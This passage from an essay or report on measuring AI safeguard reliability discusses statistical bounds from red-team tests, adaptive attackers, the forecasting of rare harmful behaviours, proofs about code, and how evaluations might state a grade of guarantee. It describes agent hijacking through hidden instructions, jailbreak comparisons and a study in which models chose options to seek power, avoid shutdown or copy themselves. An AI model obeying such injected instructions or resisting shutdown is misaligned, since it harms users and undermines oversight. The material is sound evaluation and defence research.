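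The results without safeguards show that the correlation can be large. With extended thinking, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded, all of them in 11 scenarios, where the success rate was about 43 percent. If those 11 scenarios were equally vulnerable and the other 118 unbreakable, ρ would be about 0.41 and the effective sample about 270, which gives a bound of 1.1 percent. Nobody can estimate ρ for the version with auto mode, because all its results are the same. It is therefore safer to use an effective sample of 129. The bound then means that attackers of this kind would break at most about 2.3 percent of such scenarios within ten attempts each.

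Running the same scenarios again in another configuration doesn't add to the sample of scenarios. Auto mode also stopped every attack when Opus 5 ran without extended thinking, but that test used the same 129 environments. Anthropic's computer-use test had a much smaller sample of only 14 scenarios. Even if Opus 5 had resisted every attempt in all 14, the upper bound on the share of breakable scenarios would have been about 19 percent.

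The 2.3 percent also holds only for scenarios and attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, which Anthropic selected rather than sampling the web at random. The test is harsher than ordinary browsing in some respects, since most web pages contain no attack and a real attack may go unseen, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be far below 2.3 percent. But an attacker outside the test can choose a type of page that Anthropic didn't include and keep trying for months, so the failure rate against a determined attacker could be far above 2.3 percent.

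### Attacks nobody tried and harms nobody noticed

A clean test can miss a weakness because it had too few samples, because nobody tried the attack that works, or because the judge overlooked the harm. More tests of the same kind reliably help only with the shortage of samples.

Suppose one style of attack works every time but makes up only one in 10,000 of the attacks that the testers' method produces. A test with 129 independent attacks has a 98.7 percent chance of missing it. The average failure rate is 0.01 percent, so a bound of 2.3 percent is correct, but an attacker who knows the style succeeds every time. About 30,000 tests would probably uncover the style, but no number of tests would if the testers' method never produced it.

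A random sample of attacks stands for only one attacker strategy, so the bound says little about the best strategy available.

Errors by the judge weaken the bound in a more regular way. If a judge recognises a share s of harmful outputs, then a test in which it flags nothing limits the failure rate to about

3 / (s × n).

A judge that misses half of all harmful outputs would double the bound for 129 scenarios to about 4.6 percent. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, s is zero for that kind, and the test gives no bound on it. A false alarm would appear to refute sure safety, so only a confirmed failure counts as a refutation.

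*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a drug trial records no side effects, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were. For the browser test the answer is fairly reassuring, because a program can reliably check whether an agent sent a particular email or clicked a particular button. The program would still miss any harmful side effect it wasn't written to check for. Judging free text is much less reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge, their measured success rate fell by more than half.

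In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on two decades of work on safety-critical software. They observe that fast computers now allow very extensive simulated tests, so doubts shift to the test set-up and the "oracle", the judge that decides whether each output was correct. A developer can reduce doubt about the judge by giving it outputs that experts have already classified and measuring how many harmful ones it misses. Using the same judge to grade more outputs from the tested system would not reveal its mistakes.

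### Attackers who learn from each reply

An attacker who learns from each failure can be much more likely to succeed than a fixed list of attacks. Suppose a combination lock has four digits and clicks whenever one of them is right. It has 10,000 combinations, so a fixed list of 40 opens it with probability 0.4 percent. An attacker who listens for the clicks can find the digits one at a time and will open it within 40 tries.

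A language model's replies can reveal similar information. An attacker learns what to change from a partial answer, or from a refusal that explains which word caused concern. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, so it also uses adaptive attackers. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. NIST describes public competitions in which people develop new attacks against AI models and their defences, which can also reveal types of attack that the developers hadn't imagined.

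Fixed test sets also become less informative over time. Anthropic has stopped reporting one benchmark of attacks on agents because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished between them.

An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent samples, because each depends on what happened before. The independent unit is a whole campaign against a fresh scenario. If 300 separate campaigns of 50 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the probability of success is about 1 percent for a campaign of that length by that kind of attacker, not 0.02 percent for each of the 15,000 attempts. A campaign of 500 attempts could be much more likely to succeed.

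An adaptive test also covers only the attackers used in it. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. That is useful progress, but a model trained against one attacker may have adapted to that attacker's methods, so an attacker with different methods gives better evidence. Anthropic's earlier system cards included a live contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the company was still setting up that contest when it published the card for Opus 5.

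### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest queries

A developer whose model will answer far more queries than can be tested needs a way to extrapolate from the tests. Suppose the model gives a harmless reply to each of 900 test queries. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.33 percent on its average failure rate. A failure rate that high would still mean about 300 harmful replies to 90,000 queries.

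Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows a certain behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. A tester who tries two queries once each may get two refusals, even though one query has an elicitation probability of 1 percent and the other has one of one in a billion.

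Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The forecasting method, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, estimates how this maximum grows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
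3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set the share to 1/n, find ψ on the line and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line amounts to a power law for the highest elicitation probability p* among n queries,

−log p* ≈ C × n⁻ᶜ,

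where c = −1/a and C is a constant that also depends on b. With invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten. The forecast is then about 0.2 percent for 10,000 queries and 1.7 percent for 100,000.

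Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. The line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for that choice is how well the forecasts work.

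The experiments tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries to try to draw out the answer. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments the "behaviour" was one specific harmful sentence, because a program can compute its probability directly, without sampling thousands of replies.

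Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. In misuse cases, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. To produce that average, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

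An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake, since it makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72 percent of the time. Fitting only the top ten works better because typical queries are little help in predicting the most dangerous one.

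Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each query once. This probability could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

Because a specific sentence is a narrow target, a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any reply that contained a key term from the answer. It used 10,000 queries and sampled at least 100 replies to each. The forecasts were correct 75 percent of the time about whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

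The method also worked for behaviour without an attacker. In another experiment, 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The method's estimates of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Choosing an option in a written question may differ from acting that way in a real task.

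All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their experiments used queries written in advance, not in response to the target's replies. The method therefore compensates for a small sample but doesn't account for attacks that nobody tried. It has also been checked only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while commercial models answer billions of queries a day.

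A forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as a guarantee of any strength. A developer can still use it to see that a model with no failures in testing is likely to fail at scale, which a simple count of failures can't show. The main practical obstacle is the number of samples needed to measure tiny elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce that number, and Angell and colleagues later used this method.

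### How long it would take to test for very rare failures

Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight-control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. To see one failure, a tester would on average have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

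Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as its developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare and slow to find, much as repeated attacks on a language model succeed first on the easy cases.

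Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9 percent. An observer can justify more confidence only with strong beliefs from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. That person must essentially have believed before the test that the system would run for a million hours.

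A developer's good record is limited evidence that its next product will succeed. If every product meets its requirement with the same unknown probability, and the observer again starts with a uniform prior over that probability, then after n successes in a row the next product succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86 percent. The calculation assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models.

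Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system that receives one input per month would need 16 days of testing at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit, since the feasible amount of testing depends on the system.

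Language models are easier to test than flight-control systems in one way, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once without an aircraft. But they have far more opportunities to fail. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model will cause at most one failure on average in N future queries, the developer needs about 3N test queries without a failure. For a service with a billion queries a day, showing this for a year of queries would take about 1.1 trillion tests, or three years' worth of traffic. The result would still apply only to queries like those in the test.

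Developers often hope to avoid such numbers by combining safeguards. If two layers each miss 1 percent of attacks and fail independently, an attack gets past both with probability one in 10,000. Anthropic reasons this way about the two layers of auto mode, arguing that they fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions.

The layers work at different points, so they are less likely to fail on the same attacks, but their failures may still not be independent. If the same attacks defeat both layers, the probability that an attack gets through is one in 100, rather than the one in 10,000 that independence would give. The 129 clean scenarios don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because their upper bound of 2.3 percent is above both.

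Butler and Finelli show how far off a failure estimate can be when it wrongly assumes that program versions fail independently. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran both for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If the tester assumed independence, they would estimate one joint failure in ten billion hours, a rate a thousand times too low.

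Experience with ordinary software is also a reason for caution about assuming that separate safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. Likewise, an injected instruction that closely resembles the user's request might get past both a scanner of incoming text and a classifier of outgoing actions.

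### What proofs about the code add

Knowing how a system works can support claims that no amount of testing can. In the office-assistant game, an overlooked timeout allowed harm about once in ten billion attempts. Ruling that out by testing would take about 30 billion attempts without harm, whereas an engineer reading the mail program might find the timeout in an afternoon. If the program has no such path, a proof can show this for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of.

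Structure can also refute a claim without any test, as full softmax sampling does for sure safety when no filter checks the model's replies.

Proofs also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 1993 paper that a proof may contain a mistake, and that the formal description it relies on may not match the real system and its surroundings. Better tools can reduce mistakes in proofs but not this mismatch. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

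They therefore treat a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", meaning the observer's degree of belief that the system can't fail at all, rather than as evidence that it fails rarely. If an observer is 90 percent confident in a proof that harm is impossible, the remaining 10 percent is the probability that the proof is wrong, in which case the failure rate could be anything. It is not a prediction that 10 percent of attempts will cause harm.

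Tests and proofs can then support each other. Suppose an observer thinks a coded check has a 90 percent chance of being perfect and that, if it isn't, attacks succeed 1 percent of the time. After 300 tests with no successful attack, the observer's confidence that the check is perfect rises to 99.5 percent, because an imperfect check would have had about a 5 percent chance of producing that result.

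But if an imperfect check would fail only once in a million attempts, 300 clean tests leave the confidence at 90 percent. Tests are good at exposing large mistakes in a proof or its assumptions, such as a check that the developer forgot to switch on, but they can't expose a rare path that the formal description left out.

The longer an attacker keeps trying, the more a proof adds to the evidence from tests. If an observer knows only that the system has passed t₀ hours of tests, the chance of it surviving t more hours falls towards zero as t increases. If the observer is also 90 percent confident in a proof, that chance never falls below 90 percent. Such confidence is easiest to justify for small programs with a narrow task, such as checking where an email may go, and hardest for a claim about the meaning of everything a language model might write.

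## Whether evaluations should report the grade of guarantee

A coded check that blocks every outside email and a model that has so far refused to send one can both have an attack success rate of zero in a test. The check may make the harm impossible, while the model only makes it unlikely. Evaluators could state the grade of guarantee next to the rate, so that readers know whether the evidence shows that the harm is impossible or only unlikely.

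The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The grades differ in what they imply over a long series of attempts.
2. Readers can't work out the grade from an attack success rate.
3. Evaluators can often tell which grade their evidence supports.
4. Some readers would decide differently if they knew the grade, and stating it costs little.

If all four premises hold, evaluators should report the grade of guarantee. The first premise is mathematical, and published work on testing supports much of the second. The third and fourth rest mainly on the reasoning below. None of the papers or official guidance discussed here draws this conclusion.

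### How long the product will run

A sure guarantee covers any number of attempts, but with a bound on the probability of harm per attempt, the limit on total risk rises with use. Suppose a developer shows that each attempt causes harm with probability at most one in 100 million. At 100,000 attempts a year, the chance of any harm in a year is at most 0.1 percent. If use grows a hundredfold, that limit rises to 10 percent. A customer who sees only the first year's figure can't tell whether more use would raise the limit.

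Every real product has a finite horizon, though, so a small enough probability of harm is negligible. If a company retires its assistant after ten million attempts, and each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing harm, the total risk is at most one in 100,000. Few companies would pay much to remove that risk, but most would pay a lot to cut a single attack's chance of causing harm from 50 percent to 1 percent, even though the grade of guarantee would stay the same.

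The table gives the chance of at least one harmful outcome when attempts are independent.

| Chance of harm per attempt | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | One trillion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| One in a trillion | One in a trillion | One in a billion | 63% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a single attempt, reducing the chance of harm from 50 to 1 percent removes nearly all the risk. Over 1,000 attempts, the same reduction in the chance per attempt hardly changes whether harm occurs, while a further reduction from 1 percent to one in a trillion removes nearly all the risk. Reducing the chance from there to zero matters only for systems that face many billions of attempts.

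The objection is correct that a grade without a number would be nearly useless, and that a number and a horizon are enough when both are trustworthy. But showing a failure rate of one in a trillion by testing would take about three trillion tests without a failure. A figure that small has to come from knowledge of how the system works, which an evaluator also needs to determine the grade. The horizon is often uncertain too, because a developer who limits each account to a few attempts may still not know how many accounts attackers will open.

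### What a success rate leaves out

The success rate for a single attempt does not show how often attacks succeed when they can be repeated. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which testers used hidden instructions to try to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt and 80 percent with 25. A reader who knew only the first figure and assumed that attempts had equal, independent chances of success would have predicted almost 100 percent with 25 attempts.

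The choice of attack made an even larger difference. The strongest attack included in the benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks the testers had held back. The model is now old, but an attacker can adapt to a new one in the same way.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that, in ordinary use, one agent may always fail the same tasks while another with the same average score fails different tasks each time. Suppose both score 90 percent on ten tasks. The first agent always completes nine of them safely and always fails the tenth, while the second fails each task in one run out of ten. In the terms used here, the first agent has a sure guarantee on nine tasks and no guarantee on the tenth, and the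 second has a floor of 0.9 on all ten. A developer can eliminate the first agent's failures by withdrawing the tenth task, but withdrawing one task from the second agent would still leave it failing the others in one run out of ten.

Even a comparison between two attacks can depend on how many attempts the tester allows. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request beat the science-fiction story by 32 percentage points on the model Vicuna, but the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request and the story only one. When each attack could use at most five answers, the story won by 50 percentage points. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

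The paper recommends plotting success against the number of attempts, and argues that safety guarantees should account for the total probability of failure under repeated use. Such a curve would be more informative to most readers than a grade, but it can't show whether a harm is impossible, even if it levels off.

The second premise needs a qualification. If the judge is right, a success rate above zero shows that safety isn't sure, but a rate of zero doesn't show whether it is.

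### When every model gets the same label

A bare language model's grade can be worked out without testing, and it is the same for the best and worst models on the market. Sampling from the full softmax rules out sure safety because it gives every possible reply, including harmful ones, a positive probability. But a transformer of fixed depth also has at least some fixed probability of ending its reply immediately, whatever the prompt, and an empty reply is harmless. Every such model therefore has a bounded positive guarantee of safety for one reply, however badly it behaves.

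Tests also suggest that systems with this grade can differ in how well they are protected. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, UK AISI found that every system it tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but that the level of protection varied between companies. Evaluators could leave the grade out of a claim about what a bare model might write, since it adds nothing there.

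The label becomes informative when it describes a particular harm from a whole product. CAISI's five tasks included downloading and running a malicious program, sending a stranger a login code, and sending a stranger a harmless email. A developer could take away the agent's means of running programs and still let it send email. If the restriction works, the first harm is impossible and the other two are still possible, but an average over all the tasks wouldn't show this. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately because the tasks differ in how much damage they do, and possible differences in grade are another reason to do so.

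### Whether evaluators can know the grade

The kind of evidence limits what an evaluator can truthfully claim.

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| One confirmed harmful outcome | Safety is not sure for the tested version |
| Independent tests without a failure | A bound on the probability of harm from attackers like those in the test, at a stated confidence level |
| A proof about code that enforces a rule | Sure safety in the system that the proof describes |
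| An expert's rating of "unlikely" | No grade |

Tests with no failures do not establish a bounded positive guarantee, which has to hold against every attacker. An evaluator who has only such tests should say which attackers they represent and write "none established" for the rest. That entry would be common, and customers could see from it that no guarantee has been established against those other attackers, which they could not see from "0 percent" alone.

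Proofs raise a more serious problem, since overlooking a single transition can mean that a system reported as surely safe will almost surely cause harm. This mistake could do more damage than an error in a success rate, because a customer who reads that a harm is impossible may stop watching for it.

Test results also depend on assumptions about the product, such as that the customer will run the same version with the same safeguards. An evaluator can make the grade conditional and list the conditions. For example, a customer who reads "Outside email is impossible if all mail goes through this program" can check, and keep checking, that all mail does go through it. If the evaluator can't list the conditions, or has no good reason to believe they hold, the right entry is again "none established".

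### Words that readers would misunderstand

"Almost-sure" is a poor term for a public document, because most people would take it to mean "nearly sure". Even specialists get it wrong, as the InferenceGuard paper did. "Positive" is no better, since a positive result sounds like good news.

Fortunately, a safety report rarely needs either term. In systems that choose from finite lists, almost-sure safety is sure safety, so ordinary phrases are enough:

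- "This cannot happen if the following assumptions hold."
- "This can happen, with probability at most X over Y attempts by attackers of this kind."
- "This can happen, and we have not established a limit."

For a system that allows endless retries with a fixed chance of success on each try, a fourth phrase would be "This will happen with probability 1 if an attacker never stops trying." The mathematical terms could go in an appendix.

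### From the attacker's time to expected harm

Some developers already publish much of the information needed for a fuller statement. Anthropic's system cards, for example, report attack success rates by number of attempts, setting and safeguard. Customers still have to work out what these rates mean for the harm a product might cause.

A safety case is meant to make that connection. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) construct one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They argue that the expected harm stays below a threshold.

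The argument starts with a red team that tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Banning testers would interrupt the search for weaknesses, so the developer instead adds to their recorded time, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban.

An "uplift model" then turns time into risk. If a is the expected number of serious misuse attempts per year and D the expected damage from a successful one, the yearly risk is

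a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards make the same progress take longer. If a person makes Q requests per day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes extra time E(r), then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 novices a year make a serious attempt. Each needs answers to 150 requests, and someone who gets all the answers succeeds with probability 10 percent. At five requests a day this takes 30 days, and 40 percent of the novices would keep trying that long. That gives an average of 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 successful attacks a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only 2 percent would keep trying for 90 days, the average falls to 0.1. The developer multiplies this average by the damage per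 attack and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

This is more useful for a decision than a grade alone, and it suits a finite horizon. The probability of at least one successful attack can't exceed the average number of successful attacks. So if the estimates are right and the average is 0.1 for the year, the chance of any successful attack that year is at most 10 percent.

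But the case averages over an estimated population of novices rather than covering every attacker strategy. Clymer and colleagues define novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Showing that the assistant adds no comparable risk through anyone else requires a separate step, which relies on expert judgement.

The case also relies on the developer's response to new attacks. The red team keeps searching after release. If the forecast risk is about to cross the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets any request answered. In their example, risk took three months to reach the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough.

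They describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though a developer can choose cautious values for them. They also describe some of the model's assumptions as false. One assumption is that attempts are independent. They say the approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do serious damage, or when harm follows faster than the developer can react.

Whether code blocks a harm matters most when the harm can happen quickly. If an agent can empty a bank account with a single payment, a month's notice is no use. The developer has to make the payment impossible, require a person to approve it, or accept some probability of loss.

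### What official guidance asks for

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only the few developers with the most advanced models. Those who sign must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk. They can give the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate", which is compatible with every grade of guarantee.

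Other parts of the Code come closer. Signatories must apply a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around the safeguards. They must also test safeguards under attack and match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. A developer who claims sure safety could list the proof's assumptions in these reports.

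The Code also gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as an example of what safety techniques might provide, but doesn't define the phrase. It describes people who might steal a model much more exactly. One class is a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to a million euros and no prior access to the developer. A claim about jailbreaks could describe attackers in the same way.

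UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must achieve, describing the safeguards, gathering evidence, planning regular reassessments, and justifying the claim that all this is enough. UK AISI suggests that the first step should also name the attackers and the assumptions. Its sample requirement is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out cyberattacks with the model.

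Read literally, that requires sure safety. For the third step, UK AISI lists types of evidence that include red-teaming and tests on existing datasets, which can't establish sure safety. A developer who had to name the grade of guarantee would notice the mismatch and either weaken the requirement or look for stronger evidence. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* takes the first approach, by considering which measurements and thresholds correspond to an acceptable level of risk.

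American guidance has concentrated on statistics. NIST's January 2026 draft covers automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says guidelines for other kinds of evaluation should follow. The trade outlet Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. Researchers at Princeton University point out that the draft already mentions measuring worst-case behaviour, and they want evaluators to report worst outcomes alongside averages. They cite aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target that depends on how serious its failure would be.

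A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, supports the premise that bare rates mislead. It warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. But it is about benchmark statistics, and a better confidence interval can't show that a harm is impossible.

International guidance does not settle whether evaluations should report the grade of guarantee. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice agreed among nine countries and the European Union. It covers neither safeguard testing nor the interpretation of results, but it advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

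### A sample statement

Suppose a company wants to buy an AI office assistant that reads email and web pages, answers employees' questions and sends messages to colleagues. Hired attackers ran 600 independent campaigns against it, each with up to 20 attempts on a fresh scenario, and every campaign failed. The developer could advertise "0% attack success". A fuller statement would treat the two main harms separately.

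| | Email to outsiders | False payment details |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The assistant sends no email to an address outside the company | No answer to an employee contains payment details that an attacker planted |
| Attackers covered | Anyone who can write text that the assistant reads, even with full knowledge of its design | Skilled testers who adapt their text after each reply |
| Horizon | Unlimited | One campaign of up to 20 attempts |
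| Grade | Sure, if the assumptions hold | Bounded positive against attackers like the testers; none established against others |
| Numerical bound | Probability zero | At most 0.5% per campaign, at 95% confidence |
| Kind of evidence | A proof about the mail program, and 600 campaigns that found no fault in the installed version | 600 independent campaigns without a success |
| Assumptions | All the assistant's mail goes through this program; the list of company addresses is correct; no attacker controls the server | Real scenarios resemble those in the test; the judge recognises planted details; the model and safeguards stay the same |

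The first property is deliberately narrow. The assistant might still leak data by putting it into the address of a web page it opens, or by emailing a colleague whose account an attacker controls. A developer who wants to promise that no data leaves the company must close those routes too, and the proof must cover them.

### Decisions that would change

If the company sees only "0% attack success", it has no reason to treat the two harms differently. Given the full statement, it might let the assistant send internal messages unattended but require an employee to confirm payment details by telephone. If 1,000 campaigns a year each succeeded with probability 0.5 percent, independently of the others, at least one would succeed with probability 99.3 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests don't rule out a rate of 0.5 percent.

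The company would also respond differently to incidents. One email to an outside address would refute the first claim, so the company should switch off email and look for the route it overlooked. One false bank account number would be consistent with the second claim, under which about five in 1,000 campaigns could succeed on average. The company would warn its staff, correct the payment and keep count of successful campaigns.

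When the developer replaces the language model, the proof about the mail program still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. The 600 campaigns are weak evidence about the new model, so the second claim needs new tests. A customer who had only the headline figure would have to repeat the whole evaluation or trust that nothing had changed.

The two claims also call for different further checks. Lowering the bound on false payment details to 0.05 percent would take about 6,000 clean campaigns. For the claim about outside email, another 5,400 campaigns would add little, and the money would be better spent on a second engineer to look for other ways to send mail.

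A careful reader would mostly reach the same decisions without the grade, using the horizon, the bound, the evidence and the assumptions. If a report had room for only the grade or the bound with its horizon, the bound would usually be the better choice. The grade is still worth including because it takes only a few words once the evaluator has filled in the other rows, and because a developer who wants to write "cannot happen" must then identify the part of the system that prevents it.
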